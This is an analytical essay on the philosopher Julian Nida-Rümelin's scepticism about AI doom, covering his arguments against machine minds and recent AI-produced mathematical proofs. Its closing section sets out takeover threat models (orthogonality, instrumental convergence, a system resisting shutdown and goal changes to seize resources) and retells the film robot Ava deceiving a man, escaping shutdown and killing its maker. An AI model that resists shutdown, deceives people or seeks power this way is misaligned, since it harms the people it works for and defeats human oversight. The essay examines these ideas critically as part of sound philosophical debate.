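# Julian Nida-Rümelin's scepticism about AI doom and existential risk

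## Who Nida-Rümelin is and what he says about fears of superintelligence

Julian Nida-Rümelin (born in Munich in 1954) is a German philosopher and former politician. He works on practical reason, the question of what people have reason to do, and has long argued against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong solely because of its consequences. He is an emeritus professor at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University and was minister of state for culture in Gerhard Schröder's first federal government until 2002. According to the Munich theatre Münchner Kammerspiele's page *Julian Nida-Rümelin*, he has been a director of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) since 2018 and founding rector of the Humanistic University Berlin since October 2022. He was also vice-chair of the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and government, until 2024.

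In the public debate about AI, Nida-Rümelin is sceptical both of people who fear a machine takeover and of people who hope for a machine paradise. He thinks both make the same mistake of crediting software with a mind it does not have. In his view, the danger lies in what people, companies and states do with the technology and in their attempts to pass their responsibility to it. *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022), which he wrote with his wife, the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld, is the main text. The German original came out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Many of its chapters start from a science-fiction film, which is why its argument about software keeps returning to robots.

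### The terms

Nida-Rümelin calls his position digital humanism. He holds that digital technology should extend human judgement and responsibility, and that nobody should treat the technology as having either. In *What is digital humanism*, a bidt article from about May 2024, he connects this view with authorship, his word for a person's capacity to shape a life and answer for it by weighing reasons.

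Nida-Rümelin uses "strong AI" for the thesis that there is no categorical difference between human thought and computer processes, so that software can really think, want and decide. He uses "weak AI" for the thesis that software could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding, whether or not it has a mind. (Others often use "weak AI" to mean software built for one narrow task.) He rejects both theses. They depend on a distinction between simulating a mental state, which is producing its outward behaviour, and realising it, which is actually having it. A phone assistant that sounds disappointed simulates disappointment. He thinks strong AI revives animism, the attribution of a soul or mind to things that have none.

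Two more terms come from the writers he disagrees with. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive task. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and recent work such as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still takes it from them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Neither definition mentions consciousness. Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, describes the AI version of existential risk as the possibility that AI might get out of control and endanger the existence of all humanity, or at least severely and lastingly restrict its potential. Existential-risk writers argue that advanced AI may pose such a risk. Well-known ones include Bostrom, the computer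 scientist Stuart Russell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The passage in chapter 1

In a short central passage, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld report two kinds of answer to questions about the consequences of digitalisation. Some people warn that robots will one day surpass humans in thinking and acting and turn against humanity. They name Daniel H. Wilson, a roboticist who wrote the novel *Robopocalypse*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Bostrom, with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in a footnote. Others hope for a digital world in which robots do human work as modern slaves and people enjoy a freedom they have never had. In the next paragraph, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that much suggests people will one day regard strong AI as "a form of modern animism" and a regression into childlike ways of interpreting the world.

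They never spell out the step from the two camps to the diagnosis. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. People who fear a takeover expect software to surpass humans in thinking and acting and then to turn against them.
2. People who hope for a paradise expect software that improves itself, reasons better than humans and serves them.
3. Both expectations assume strong AI, i.e. software that really thinks, wants and decides.
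4. Software simulates thinking, wanting and deciding. It does not realise them.
5. So both camps attribute a mind to something that has none, which is animism.
6. So neither the fear nor the hope is a sound guide to what the technology will do.

A fair amount of this is in the text on the hopeful side. A page later they attack what they call "Silicon Valley ideology", in which, they say, AI is a self-improving, hyper-rational, "increasingly ensouled" system and software engineers take the place of God. So at least some of the optimists hold premise 3. But the hope they report in the central passage is only that robots will do the work, and robots need no mind for that, just as a washing machine needs no desire to free people from washing.

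The support for premise 3 is thinner on the fearful side, consisting mostly of the order of the paragraphs and the phrase about robots turning against humanity, which suggests a hostile will. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld quote no sentence in which Hawking or Bostrom predicts a conscious machine, and premise 3 doesn't obviously fit two warnings in their footnotes. The Hawking quote, from a 2015 interview with the magazine *Focus*, is about a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it, which is a worry about people. Metzinger, in their paraphrase, worries that an AI arms race could end in superintelligent software that detaches itself from its computer and spreads like a large, uncontrollable virus, and viruses spread without having minds.

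The afterword raises a separate problem for step 5. In it they distinguish two readings of strong AI. On the animistic reading, which they find in many Hollywood films, software has mental properties just as people do. On the materialist reading, brains are just complex computers, and talk of beliefs and feelings will die out as science advances. If anything, someone who holds the materialist reading denies that people have souls rather than attributing one to the machine. Nida-Rümelin connects the two readings in the 2024 article, where he writes that AI animism tips over into a mechanistic picture of humanity once people start to see themselves as digital machines. That may well be how the two ideas are connected in the culture, but they are still different ideas, and the charge of childishness fits only the animistic one.

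Finally, premise 4 is about the present. In chapter 20, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept that, from one respectable philosophical standpoint, nobody can rule out that software will one day have mental states. They deny only that current digital technology has them. Hawking and Bostrom were warning about future systems, so a premise about the software of 2018 or 2022 does not contradict them unless one also assumes that no later software will have mental states.

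### Three reasons for rejecting two camps

Earlier in the same chapter, however, they give a separate reason for rejecting each camp. Digital humanism, they write, differs from the "apocalyptics" because it trusts human reason, and from the "euphorics" because it respects the systematic limits of digital technology. The animism diagnosis is a third reason, which is meant to apply to both camps.

The three can be held separately, though they are easy to confuse. Trust in human reason is a claim about people, presumably that they can recognise a dangerous technology in time and govern it. One could believe this and also believe that machines will someday have minds. The limits of digital technology are a claim about software. Oddly, they use this claim only against the euphorics, though if software cannot think or want, that ought to count against the fear at least as much as against the hope.

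Perhaps the introduction is just loosely worded. But it may also be that the fear partly survives the point about minds, and that the real answer to it is confidence that people will stay in charge. If so, his scepticism depends less on the philosophy of mind than its prominence in the book suggests, and much more on whether that confidence is justified. The afterword makes the confidence conditional, since it describes digital technologies as ambivalent, like all earlier ones, and says the outcome depends on how people use and develop them. In Metzinger's arms race, people develop them badly, so for someone with that worry, "trust human reason" mostly restates what is in doubt.

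### Golems, robots and a masochistic fantasy

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also offer an explanation of why people find the takeover story so compelling. The dream of making artificial beings is thousands of years old, and they trace it from Prometheus, who shaped thinking creatures out of clay and suffered for it, through the medieval Golem to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose creature is met with disgust, becomes full of hatred and kills. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a company sells artificial workers, who rebel against their slavery and wipe out humanity. *The Matrix* and other films continue this tradition. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think the myths take on the look of each new technology but stay essentially the same.

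They also draw on psychoanalysis. In a 1913 essay, Sigmund Freud traced the belief that objects have souls to the small child's wish for omnipotence and a refusal to grow up, and they apply this to people who see a mind in a machine. They explain the idea of extinction differently, using the film *Ex Machina*, in which the programmer Nathan builds a robot called Ava and invites a young employee, Caleb, to test whether it is conscious. Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossil skeletons in Africa, as upright apes with crude tools who were "all set for extinction". They read this as an expression of masochistic fantasies about the extinction of Western civilisation rather than a realistic prophecy, though Nathan is talking about the whole species, not only the West. On their reading of the film, Caleb's mistake is to project feelings onto Ava that it does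 not have.

The obvious objection is that the origin of a fear does not show it to be false. Nuclear weapons exist even if a person fears nuclear war because they grew up reading the Book of Revelation.

Several of their own examples strengthen the objection, because they show that a childish wish can precede a real invention, and a masochistic dread can precede a real danger in the same way. They point out that Captain Kirk's folding communicator in *Star Trek* became a real Motorola telephone some decades later. In the chapter on transhumanism, the movement to push human abilities past their natural limits by technical means, they say Freud would have seen an unconscious fantasy of omnipotence in *Iron Man*, but they grant that such fantasies have often driven real inventions, including flight. They also write that concrete technical options now seem to be giving the old myths new life.

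The Golem also fits their argument poorly. They describe it as mute and incapable of reason, but very strong and able to carry out orders. Nobody who fears a Golem credits it with a mind, so at least one of the old stories is about power without judgement and doesn't illustrate animism in the sense they need.

The cultural account still gives a reason to discount films, and maybe opinion polls. If people would dread artificial beings whatever the evidence, then widespread dread is poor evidence of danger, and so is the vividness of the scenario. But the account doesn't refute an argument with stated premises. To do that, one has to find a false premise or a bad step. The method is also a bit too flexible. Hope is read as infantile omnipotence and fear as masochism, and a hostile analyst could read calm about AI as denial.

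In chapter 18 of the book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that the "apocalyptic vision" which has accompanied all disruptive innovations is probably unfounded this time as well. This is easy to misquote in a discussion of existential risk, but the vision they mean is mass unemployment. They cite weak productivity growth during digitalisation and past cases such as the nineteenth century, when machines drove workers off the land and made possible a huge increase in jobs elsewhere. They don't claim that the argument extends to human extinction, which has no past cases to compare because it could happen only once.

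### What he has said since 2023

*Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What can and may artificial intelligence do?"; Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2023) is an updated and expanded paperback edition of the German book, published in October 2023. HeiCAD, the AI centre of the university in Düsseldorf, says in its announcement of a keynote by Nida-Rümelin that the additions concern ChatGPT and the metaverse. In London Speaker Bureau's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), on 2 May 2024, he discussed AI's effects on society, using ChatGPT as his example.

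In the bidt article, which dates from about the same time, Nida-Rümelin objects to treating ChatGPT as though it really understood questions and gave benevolent, cooperative advice. He calls this a trap of animism, applying to a chatbot the diagnosis he made about film robots in 2018. He does not mention extinction, and the error he describes is too much trust in a machine rather than the fear he attributes to Hawking and Bostrom.

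His later material is similar. bidt's *Julian Nida-Rümelin in Bayern 2 discussion on dealing with digital transformation* announces a Bavarian radio podcast of 3 April 2025 about the skills people need for the future. The abstract of his HeiCAD keynote is undated but must be from 2025 or later, because the page lists a 2025 book of his. In the abstract he describes old fantasies of human omnipotence returning as transhumanism, and a libertarian belief in the pure global market merging in Silicon Valley with Nietzsche's superhuman. He counters with the principle that only human beings bear responsibility. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir*, edited by Schmiedchen, von Gernler and colleagues (2026), includes his chapter on what he calls a paradox in the AI-friendly position. Also in 2026, a university press in Bogotá published *Humanismo digital*, the Spanish translation of his book with Weidenfeld,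 with the 2022 preface.

There is no known statement from 2025 or 2026 in which Nida-Rümelin directly addresses superintelligence or the extinction warnings. In the keynote abstract, he criticises the optimists. His case against the pessimists is still essentially the one he and Weidenfeld made in 2018. They wrote it with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in mind, seven years before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

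## Why he denies that machines think or could fully simulate thinking

Nida-Rümelin argues against strong AI by denying that software has a mind, and against weak AI by denying that software could ever reproduce all of human judgement. Either claim could be true without the other, since a machine with no inner life might still outperform people at everything, and a machine that felt pain might be very bad at mathematics. Only the second claim limits what machines can do, so it ought to matter more to anyone who worries about very capable systems.

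Nida-Rümelin doesn't always separate the claim that machines don't think from the claim that they couldn't fully simulate thinking. In chapter 5 of *Digital Humanism*, he and Weidenfeld reject weak AI partly because, if software could simulate every human ability, it would be unclear how to tell human from artificial intelligence. But in chapter 3 they write that digital processes only simulate mental ones, "even if that simulation were perfect". If even a perfect simulation would not be a mental process, a humanist doesn't need to refute weak AI.

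### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine minds. Nida-Rümelin retells it in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, an essay for the digital humanism initiative in Vienna.

A person who speaks only English sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules explain how to match symbols from different batches by shape alone, and which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the returned symbols answers, and the rulebook a program. The person inside knows none of this, but gets so good at following the rules that the answers are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's. An observer outside concludes that someone in the room speaks Chinese.

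The person in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but understands no Chinese. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese. The same argument applies to any program, so no computer understands anything merely because of the program it runs. Nida-Rümelin adds that a speaker of Chinese refers to things with her words, has aims in uttering them and forms expectations from what she hears, while the room does none of this.

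According to the systems reply to the Chinese room argument, the person in the room is only the processor, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether the other system understands it. Intuitions about this case are probably weak evidence for either side, because it sounds absurd both that one head could contain two minds and that a person could memorise a rulebook that can handle any conversation in Chinese.

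Nida-Rümelin's version is more vulnerable to this reply than Searle's. Searle starts from the person's lack of understanding, which everyone grants, whereas Nida-Rümelin directly asserts that the system does not understand, which is the point in dispute. Another objection is that a robot with cameras and arms might connect its words with objects. Searle thought camera signals would only give the person in the room more symbols to shuffle, but this answer again depends on whether one looks for understanding in the person or in the whole system.

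### Does a computer even have syntax?

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle granted that a machine has syntax, i.e. rules about the shape and order of signs, and denied only that it has meaning. In 1990 he argued that it has no syntax of its own either, because signs are signs only by human agreement. A physical description of a computer's sequence of electrical states contains no signs, grammatical rules or algorithms. People assign symbols to those states, so the syntax exists only relative to an observer. Searle even said that, under some assignment, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call the argument "radical, simple, and true".

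One reply is that the assignment is much less free than this. A computer running a word processor would have done something different if the user had pressed a different key. This dependable pattern of responses exists whether or not anyone observes it, and the molecules in a wall have no such pattern.

A bigger problem is that the argument seems to apply to brains too. A brain goes through a sequence of electrochemical states, and a physical description of them includes no beliefs or intentions. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves write in a footnote to chapter 20 that intentions and reasons are not a possible object of physics. If the absence of beliefs and intentions from a physical description shows that a computer doesn't think, it also shows that a brain doesn't. Searle avoided this conclusion by claiming that brains have causal powers that produce meaning and that programs lack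 them. Nida-Rümelin avoids it by claiming that mental properties cannot be reduced to physical ones. Either claim might be right, but then that claim would distinguish people from computers, and the argument about syntax would add nothing.

It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of chapter 11, where they say that one of the central differences between robots and humans is that robots function according to an algorithm and humans do not. If algorithms exist only for observers, a robot has no algorithm of its own either.

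### Behaviourism and functionalism

Nida-Rümelin often writes as though the alternative to his view were behaviourism, the theory that having a mental state is just behaving in a certain way. His counterexamples are good. A dentist's patient can be in pain while keeping still so as not to disturb the treatment, and so can a super-Spartan, an imaginary person who shows no emotion even in extreme pain. So pain is not the same as pain behaviour, and a machine that cries out need not feel anything.

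However, many defenders of machine minds are functionalists. They hold that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes in combination with other states. They can account for the dentist's patient. The drill causes pain, which causes a wish to pull away, but a stronger wish to get the tooth fixed keeps the head still. Hilary Putnam, who invented the super-Spartans to attack behaviourism, was himself a founder of functionalism, though he later gave it up. In the Vienna essay Nida-Rümelin also cites a 1981 paper by Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored list. Block argued that getting its answers this way means the machine isn't intelligent. A functionalist can agree and add that another machine might get its answers in the right way.

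The argument from qualia, the felt qualities of experience, is a more serious threat to functionalism. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take it from Thomas Nagel, who argued that complete knowledge of a bat's brain would not tell anyone what it is like to be the bat. They also use Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has lived only in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, yet learns something new when she first sees a blue sky. Causal roles may leave out how an experience feels, but facts about neurons leave it out too, and bats presumably have experiences, so the argument does not establish which things have them.

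In the end they rely on resemblance. They argue that people recognise minds in each other and in mammals that are similar enough to them, and that nothing suggests digital processes realise mental states. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on evidence, which can change.

### Rights for machines, and the concession

In chapter 2, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue on practical grounds that if today's software were conscious, people would have to restrict its use immediately and grant it basic rights. Killing it, even painlessly, would be wrong, and so would manipulating it, because nobody may treat a rational being as a mere instrument. Yet people throw old computers away without regret, including the philosophers who say in seminars that humans and machines are indistinguishable. In the afterword, they warn that strong AI would even hinder technical progress.

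This argument shows that hardly anyone acts on a belief in machine minds and that people would lose a lot by doing so, but not that the belief is false. Slave-owners also had a settled practice and a lot to lose. If there is real doubt about machine minds, the argument is a reason for caution, since a mistake would mean mistreating a great many beings.

They acknowledge real doubt, and deny that machines have minds only "as things stand". In chapter 20 they concede that future software might have mental states, and even the capacity for insight. They base this on emergentism, the view that higher-level properties, such as those of living things, are compatible with the laws of physics but not reducible to them. A newborn child probably has no beliefs and pursues no aims, but a few months later it clearly does both, and the transition is gradual. They also see no principled argument that only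 biological matter can have feelings, beliefs or intentions.

The Chinese Room was supposed to apply to every program, including future ones. It is compatible with the concession if a future machine might have a mind because of its physical make-up rather than its program. But then the Chinese Room only shows that good conversation doesn't prove a mind, which is a much weaker claim than the title of chapter 11, "Why AIs Can't Think".

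The concession also weakens their charge that people who treat machines as moral agents commit a category mistake. To make such a mistake is to apply to one kind of thing a description that only makes sense for another, like asking what the number seven weighs. In *Digitaler Animismus* (2021), the theologian Thorsten Moos calls this charge "Debattenhygiene ex cathedra", roughly a clean-up of the debate by papal decree. He objects that it cannot explain why people keep asking how a self-driving car should decide. Moos does not believe in machine minds either. He stipulates that AI systems are not moral subjects, since people do not treat them as having dignity in the full sense. He adds that if machines one day made it impossible to withhold that recognition, people would have to discuss the question with the machines.

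People can keep asking a bad question, as astrology shows. No advance in technology could make the number seven gain weight. By contrast, if software might one day have mental states, crediting it with them now is an ordinary factual error, and showing this requires evidence about the software.

### Gödel's theorem

Nida-Rümelin denies that any software, present or future, could fully simulate human judgement. He bases this mainly on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

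A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference such that a mechanical procedure can list everything the system proves. According to the first incompleteness theorem, if a formal system F is consistent (it never proves both a sentence and its negation) and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then its language contains a sentence such that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation. This is the now usual form of the theorem, which includes an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser. Gödel built a sentence G that amounts to the statement that F does not prove G. If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

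Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld paraphrase this as meaning that some true theorems "cannot be mathematically proven". That gets the order of the quantifiers wrong. For every system there is a sentence that system cannot prove, but it doesn't follow that there is a sentence no system can prove. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line but has an unprovable sentence of its own.

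The philosopher John Lucas used the theorem against the idea that minds are machines in 1961:

1. Suppose a machine M can establish exactly those truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can.
2. M corresponds to a formal system, so if M is consistent, there is a true sentence G that M cannot establish.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

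The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that conscious understanding involves something no computer can simulate.

Putnam had already found the gap in 1960. The mathematician can prove only that *if* M is consistent, then G is true, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. But M is supposed to model the mathematician's own abilities, so the mathematician would have to know that those abilities are consistent. It isn't clear that people are good at judging this. Gottlob Frege trusted the system on which he wanted to found arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that, for all Lucas had shown, people might be machines that cannot find out which machines they are.

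Another, simpler problem is that a program that simulates a mathematician doesn't have to be a consistent system. It can guess, make mistakes and retract claims, as mathematicians do.

Nida-Rümelin's confidence varies. In the Vienna essay he writes that one "can interpret" the theorem as proof that the human mind does not work like an algorithm, and he is agnostic about Penrose's idea that consciousness itself may depend on incompleteness. In the afterword to the book, he and Weidenfeld call the results "a conclusive refutation of the weak AI thesis". The essay's wording is about right, although a sentence earlier he cites Lucas for a much stronger claim. The afterword's "conclusive" is not defensible while the objection about consistency has no generally accepted answer.

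The argument is also hard to reconcile with chapter 20, which allows that software-controlled systems might one day have insight. If they might, then something that runs an algorithm can have insight. Moos also suspects that, even if the argument were sound, it would not apply to robots whose cognition depends essentially on sensing and moving.

Gödel's theorem is about arithmetic, and human judgement covers a lot more. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld try to extend the argument to moral judgement through dilemmas, such as that of the mother in *Sophie's Choice* who must decide which of her children will live. They suggest, without deriving it from the theorem, that dilemmas express a general non-computability of moral deliberation, because computers deliver unambiguous results. But Sophie also makes a single choice. It is a dilemma because an obligation remains unmet afterwards, and a program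 could represent that.

### Can a machine write proofs?

In the essay, Nida-Rümelin also writes that even first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", does not allow for "algorithmic proof writing", and he gives Gödel's incompleteness theorem as the reason. This confuses writing proofs with deciding whether a sentence is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic and always answer correctly whether it is logically valid. But a machine can write the proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols that can be checked mechanically, so a machine can go through all strings in order of length and keep the ones that are proofs. By Gödel's earlier *completeness* theorem, every valid sentence has a proof, so the machine eventually finds one. If a sentence is not valid, the machine may search forever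 without establishing that no proof exists.

A footnote in the book goes further and suggests that no Turing machine can produce certain fairly easy proofs step by step. That is false, because for any finite sequence of sentences there is a Turing machine that prints it. People also lack a decision procedure for first-order logic, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish them from machines.

Going through all strings is useless in practice because there are far too many of them. Developments in late 2026 have made it harder to defend the view that finding a deep proof takes insight, whatever a machine could do with unlimited time. One could still have held that view when the book came out.

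In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The conjecture, from 2009, concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It says that if the values vary enough, at least one variable must have an influence on them of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, and the proof establishes a minimum of roughly 1/d⁶. It follows that, on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that some researchers had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture. The proof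 checker Lean has verified the proof, and human experts have understood it.

Two weeks later, a mathematician at Anthropic obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, from the company's models. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model built a counterexample. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes a rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate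 checkers.

None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem. Lean works within a fixed formal system, so an endless enumeration of proofs would have reached these theorems too. But the same is true of almost everything human mathematicians have ever proved. Mathematicians rarely need the sentences that, by Gödel's theorem, a given machine cannot prove, so machines could be subject to this limit and still be better than people at nearly all of mathematics.

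Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld contrast the chess computer, which calculates enormous numbers of positions, with the human player, who considers only a few relevant moves. But a program that finds a proof of 17.4 million lines must also skip nearly every possible step rather than enumerate them blindly, so the contrast no longer separates people from machines very well.

### Genuine innovation

His other argument against full simulation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. If people were as deterministic as Turing machines, Nida-Rümelin writes in the Vienna essay, one could in principle foresee what they will believe. Future knowledge would then already be part of present knowledge, and there would be no genuine innovation. He finds it more plausible that weak AI is false than that nothing is ever really new.

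The argument wrongly assumes that whatever is determined is already known. The trillionth digit of pi was fixed before anyone calculated it, but calculating it still gave people new knowledge. Often the quickest way to learn what a deterministic program will do is to run it. Popper himself argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If that is true of calculating machines, then being a machine doesn't rule out gaining knowledge that could not be predicted.

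In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, writes in messages quoted on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

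According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems of Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. But nobody already had a code like the one Moshkovitz describes. Nida-Rümelin could answer that it is not a *genuine* innovation because no mind produced it. "Genuine" would then no longer mean new, though, and the argument would assume that machines have no minds instead of independently supporting his claim that they cannot fully simulate thinking.

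### Proof without understanding

The proofs don't settle whether the models understand anything. A checker verifies only that each line follows from earlier ones, so a proof can pass without anyone grasping the idea. Novaknown reports that, as of late November, no human had read the Riemann proof or could explain why it works. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

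The evidence is mixed when the models are held to the same standard. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why it could use earlier work despite known impossibility results. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component achieved, it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper. Someone who accepts the Chinese Room argument will not count even a perfect explanation as understanding, so no such performance could settle the matter for Nida-Rümelin.

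He can therefore accept all these proofs and still deny that the software thinks. In chapter 11, however, he and Weidenfeld argued that software could not reliably pick out a street sign in a picture, and that translation programs could never be perfect, because they did not really perceive or understand anything. If software can prove the Riemann hypothesis without insight, we can't reliably predict what it will fail at from its lack of insight.

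## Whether a takeover requires a machine with a mind

Even if Nida-Rümelin is right that no software thinks, wants or decides anything, that answers the fear of a takeover only if a takeover would require software that does. Existential-risk writers mostly deny that it would. Their standard argument comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which begins by criticising what amounts to animism. Its examples are people saying that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate, or that the car didn't want to start. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make the same complaint about people who resent a disobedient PC.

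Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less like us than a space alien, because the alien would at least have evolved and would probably care about food and injury. One of his examples of a dangerous goal is calculating the decimals of pi. He isn't predicting that an AI would be hateful or ambitious.

### The argument from goals

With the parts that other writers have added, the argument goes roughly like this:

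1. People build a system that is extremely good at finding means to ends.
2. Being good at this puts hardly any limit on what the system's final goal is.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that the goal includes everything people care about.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources.
5. A sufficiently capable system could do these things against human opposition.
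6. So it might destroy or permanently disempower humanity while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with humanity.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that turning the planet into a pi calculator is wrong. Parfit imagines a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

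Nida-Rümelin believes that there are objective reasons and that software cannot weigh them. If anything, this supports the orthogonality thesis, because if no amount of computing gives a machine moral judgement, making it better at planning won't make it kinder. His view is a bigger problem for optimists who expect a superintelligence to be wise than for people who fear a takeover.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system can do more for its goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent both a shutdown and changes to the goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources also help with nearly any goal.

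A modest goal doesn't necessarily stop an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them to be surer of the number, so it has a use for more resources as long as it has nothing better to do. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or one that may gain little by expanding because its rivals are equally powerful.

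Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the best-known reasons for thinking that the goal will be wrong. Russell uses the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. People who write down an objective usually leave something out, and a system that maximises the objective may sacrifice whatever they left out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody writes down the goals of current AIs. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.

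### Which steps need a mind

None of the steps involves consciousness. Russell asks his readers to imagine a program that, when run, will carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program carries out a plan that beats its opponent. Learning that the program was also conscious would give them no reason to change their prediction. Bostrom even allows for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires.

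Understanding is a bit more complicated, because to avoid a shutdown the system has to predict that a technician is about to switch it off. Nida-Rümelin would say that it only simulates understanding this, but simulation is enough for it to avoid the shutdown. Searle liked to point out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Some simulations, however, have the same effects as the thing they simulate. A program that simulates playing chess still makes chess moves, and a simulated instruction to a bank still moves real money.

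The argument probably does need something like intention, because it depends on the system steering towards the same outcome over a long time and in varied circumstances. Someone could reasonably doubt that chatbots do this, or that training will produce systems that do. But this is a question about behaviour, which testers can investigate without deciding whether software has intentions in the full sense. In chapter 4 of *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld distinguish action, which comes from weighing reasons, from mere behaviour, such as that of birds. This distinction would make no difference to the people subjected to a takeover.

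Metzinger, whose warning they cite in a footnote, co-authored a German-language discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks", 2015), that treats the loss of control over a superintelligence and the possibility of artificial consciousness as separate problems. Consciousness matters in the second because a conscious machine might suffer. So a person can worry about machine minds for the machines' sake and about a takeover for humanity's sake, and be wrong about only one of them.

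### Ava

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are convinced that Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, feels nothing. Its maker, Nathan, used recordings from the world's phones to teach it to read and imitate faces, and he programmed it to want freedom. It finds out that he plans to switch it off and recycle its parts. It then persuades Caleb that it loves him, escapes with his help, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in a room to starve. On their reading, it is only following its program.

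This is very close to instrumental convergence. Nathan gave Ava its goal, and avoiding the shutdown and deceiving Caleb are means to it. In chapter 8 they write that Ava uses its knowledge of people to achieve "her own goal", although they say in the same chapter that AIs have no intentions. They evidently need a notion of a goal that doesn't require intentions to describe the film, and that notion is enough for Bostrom's argument.

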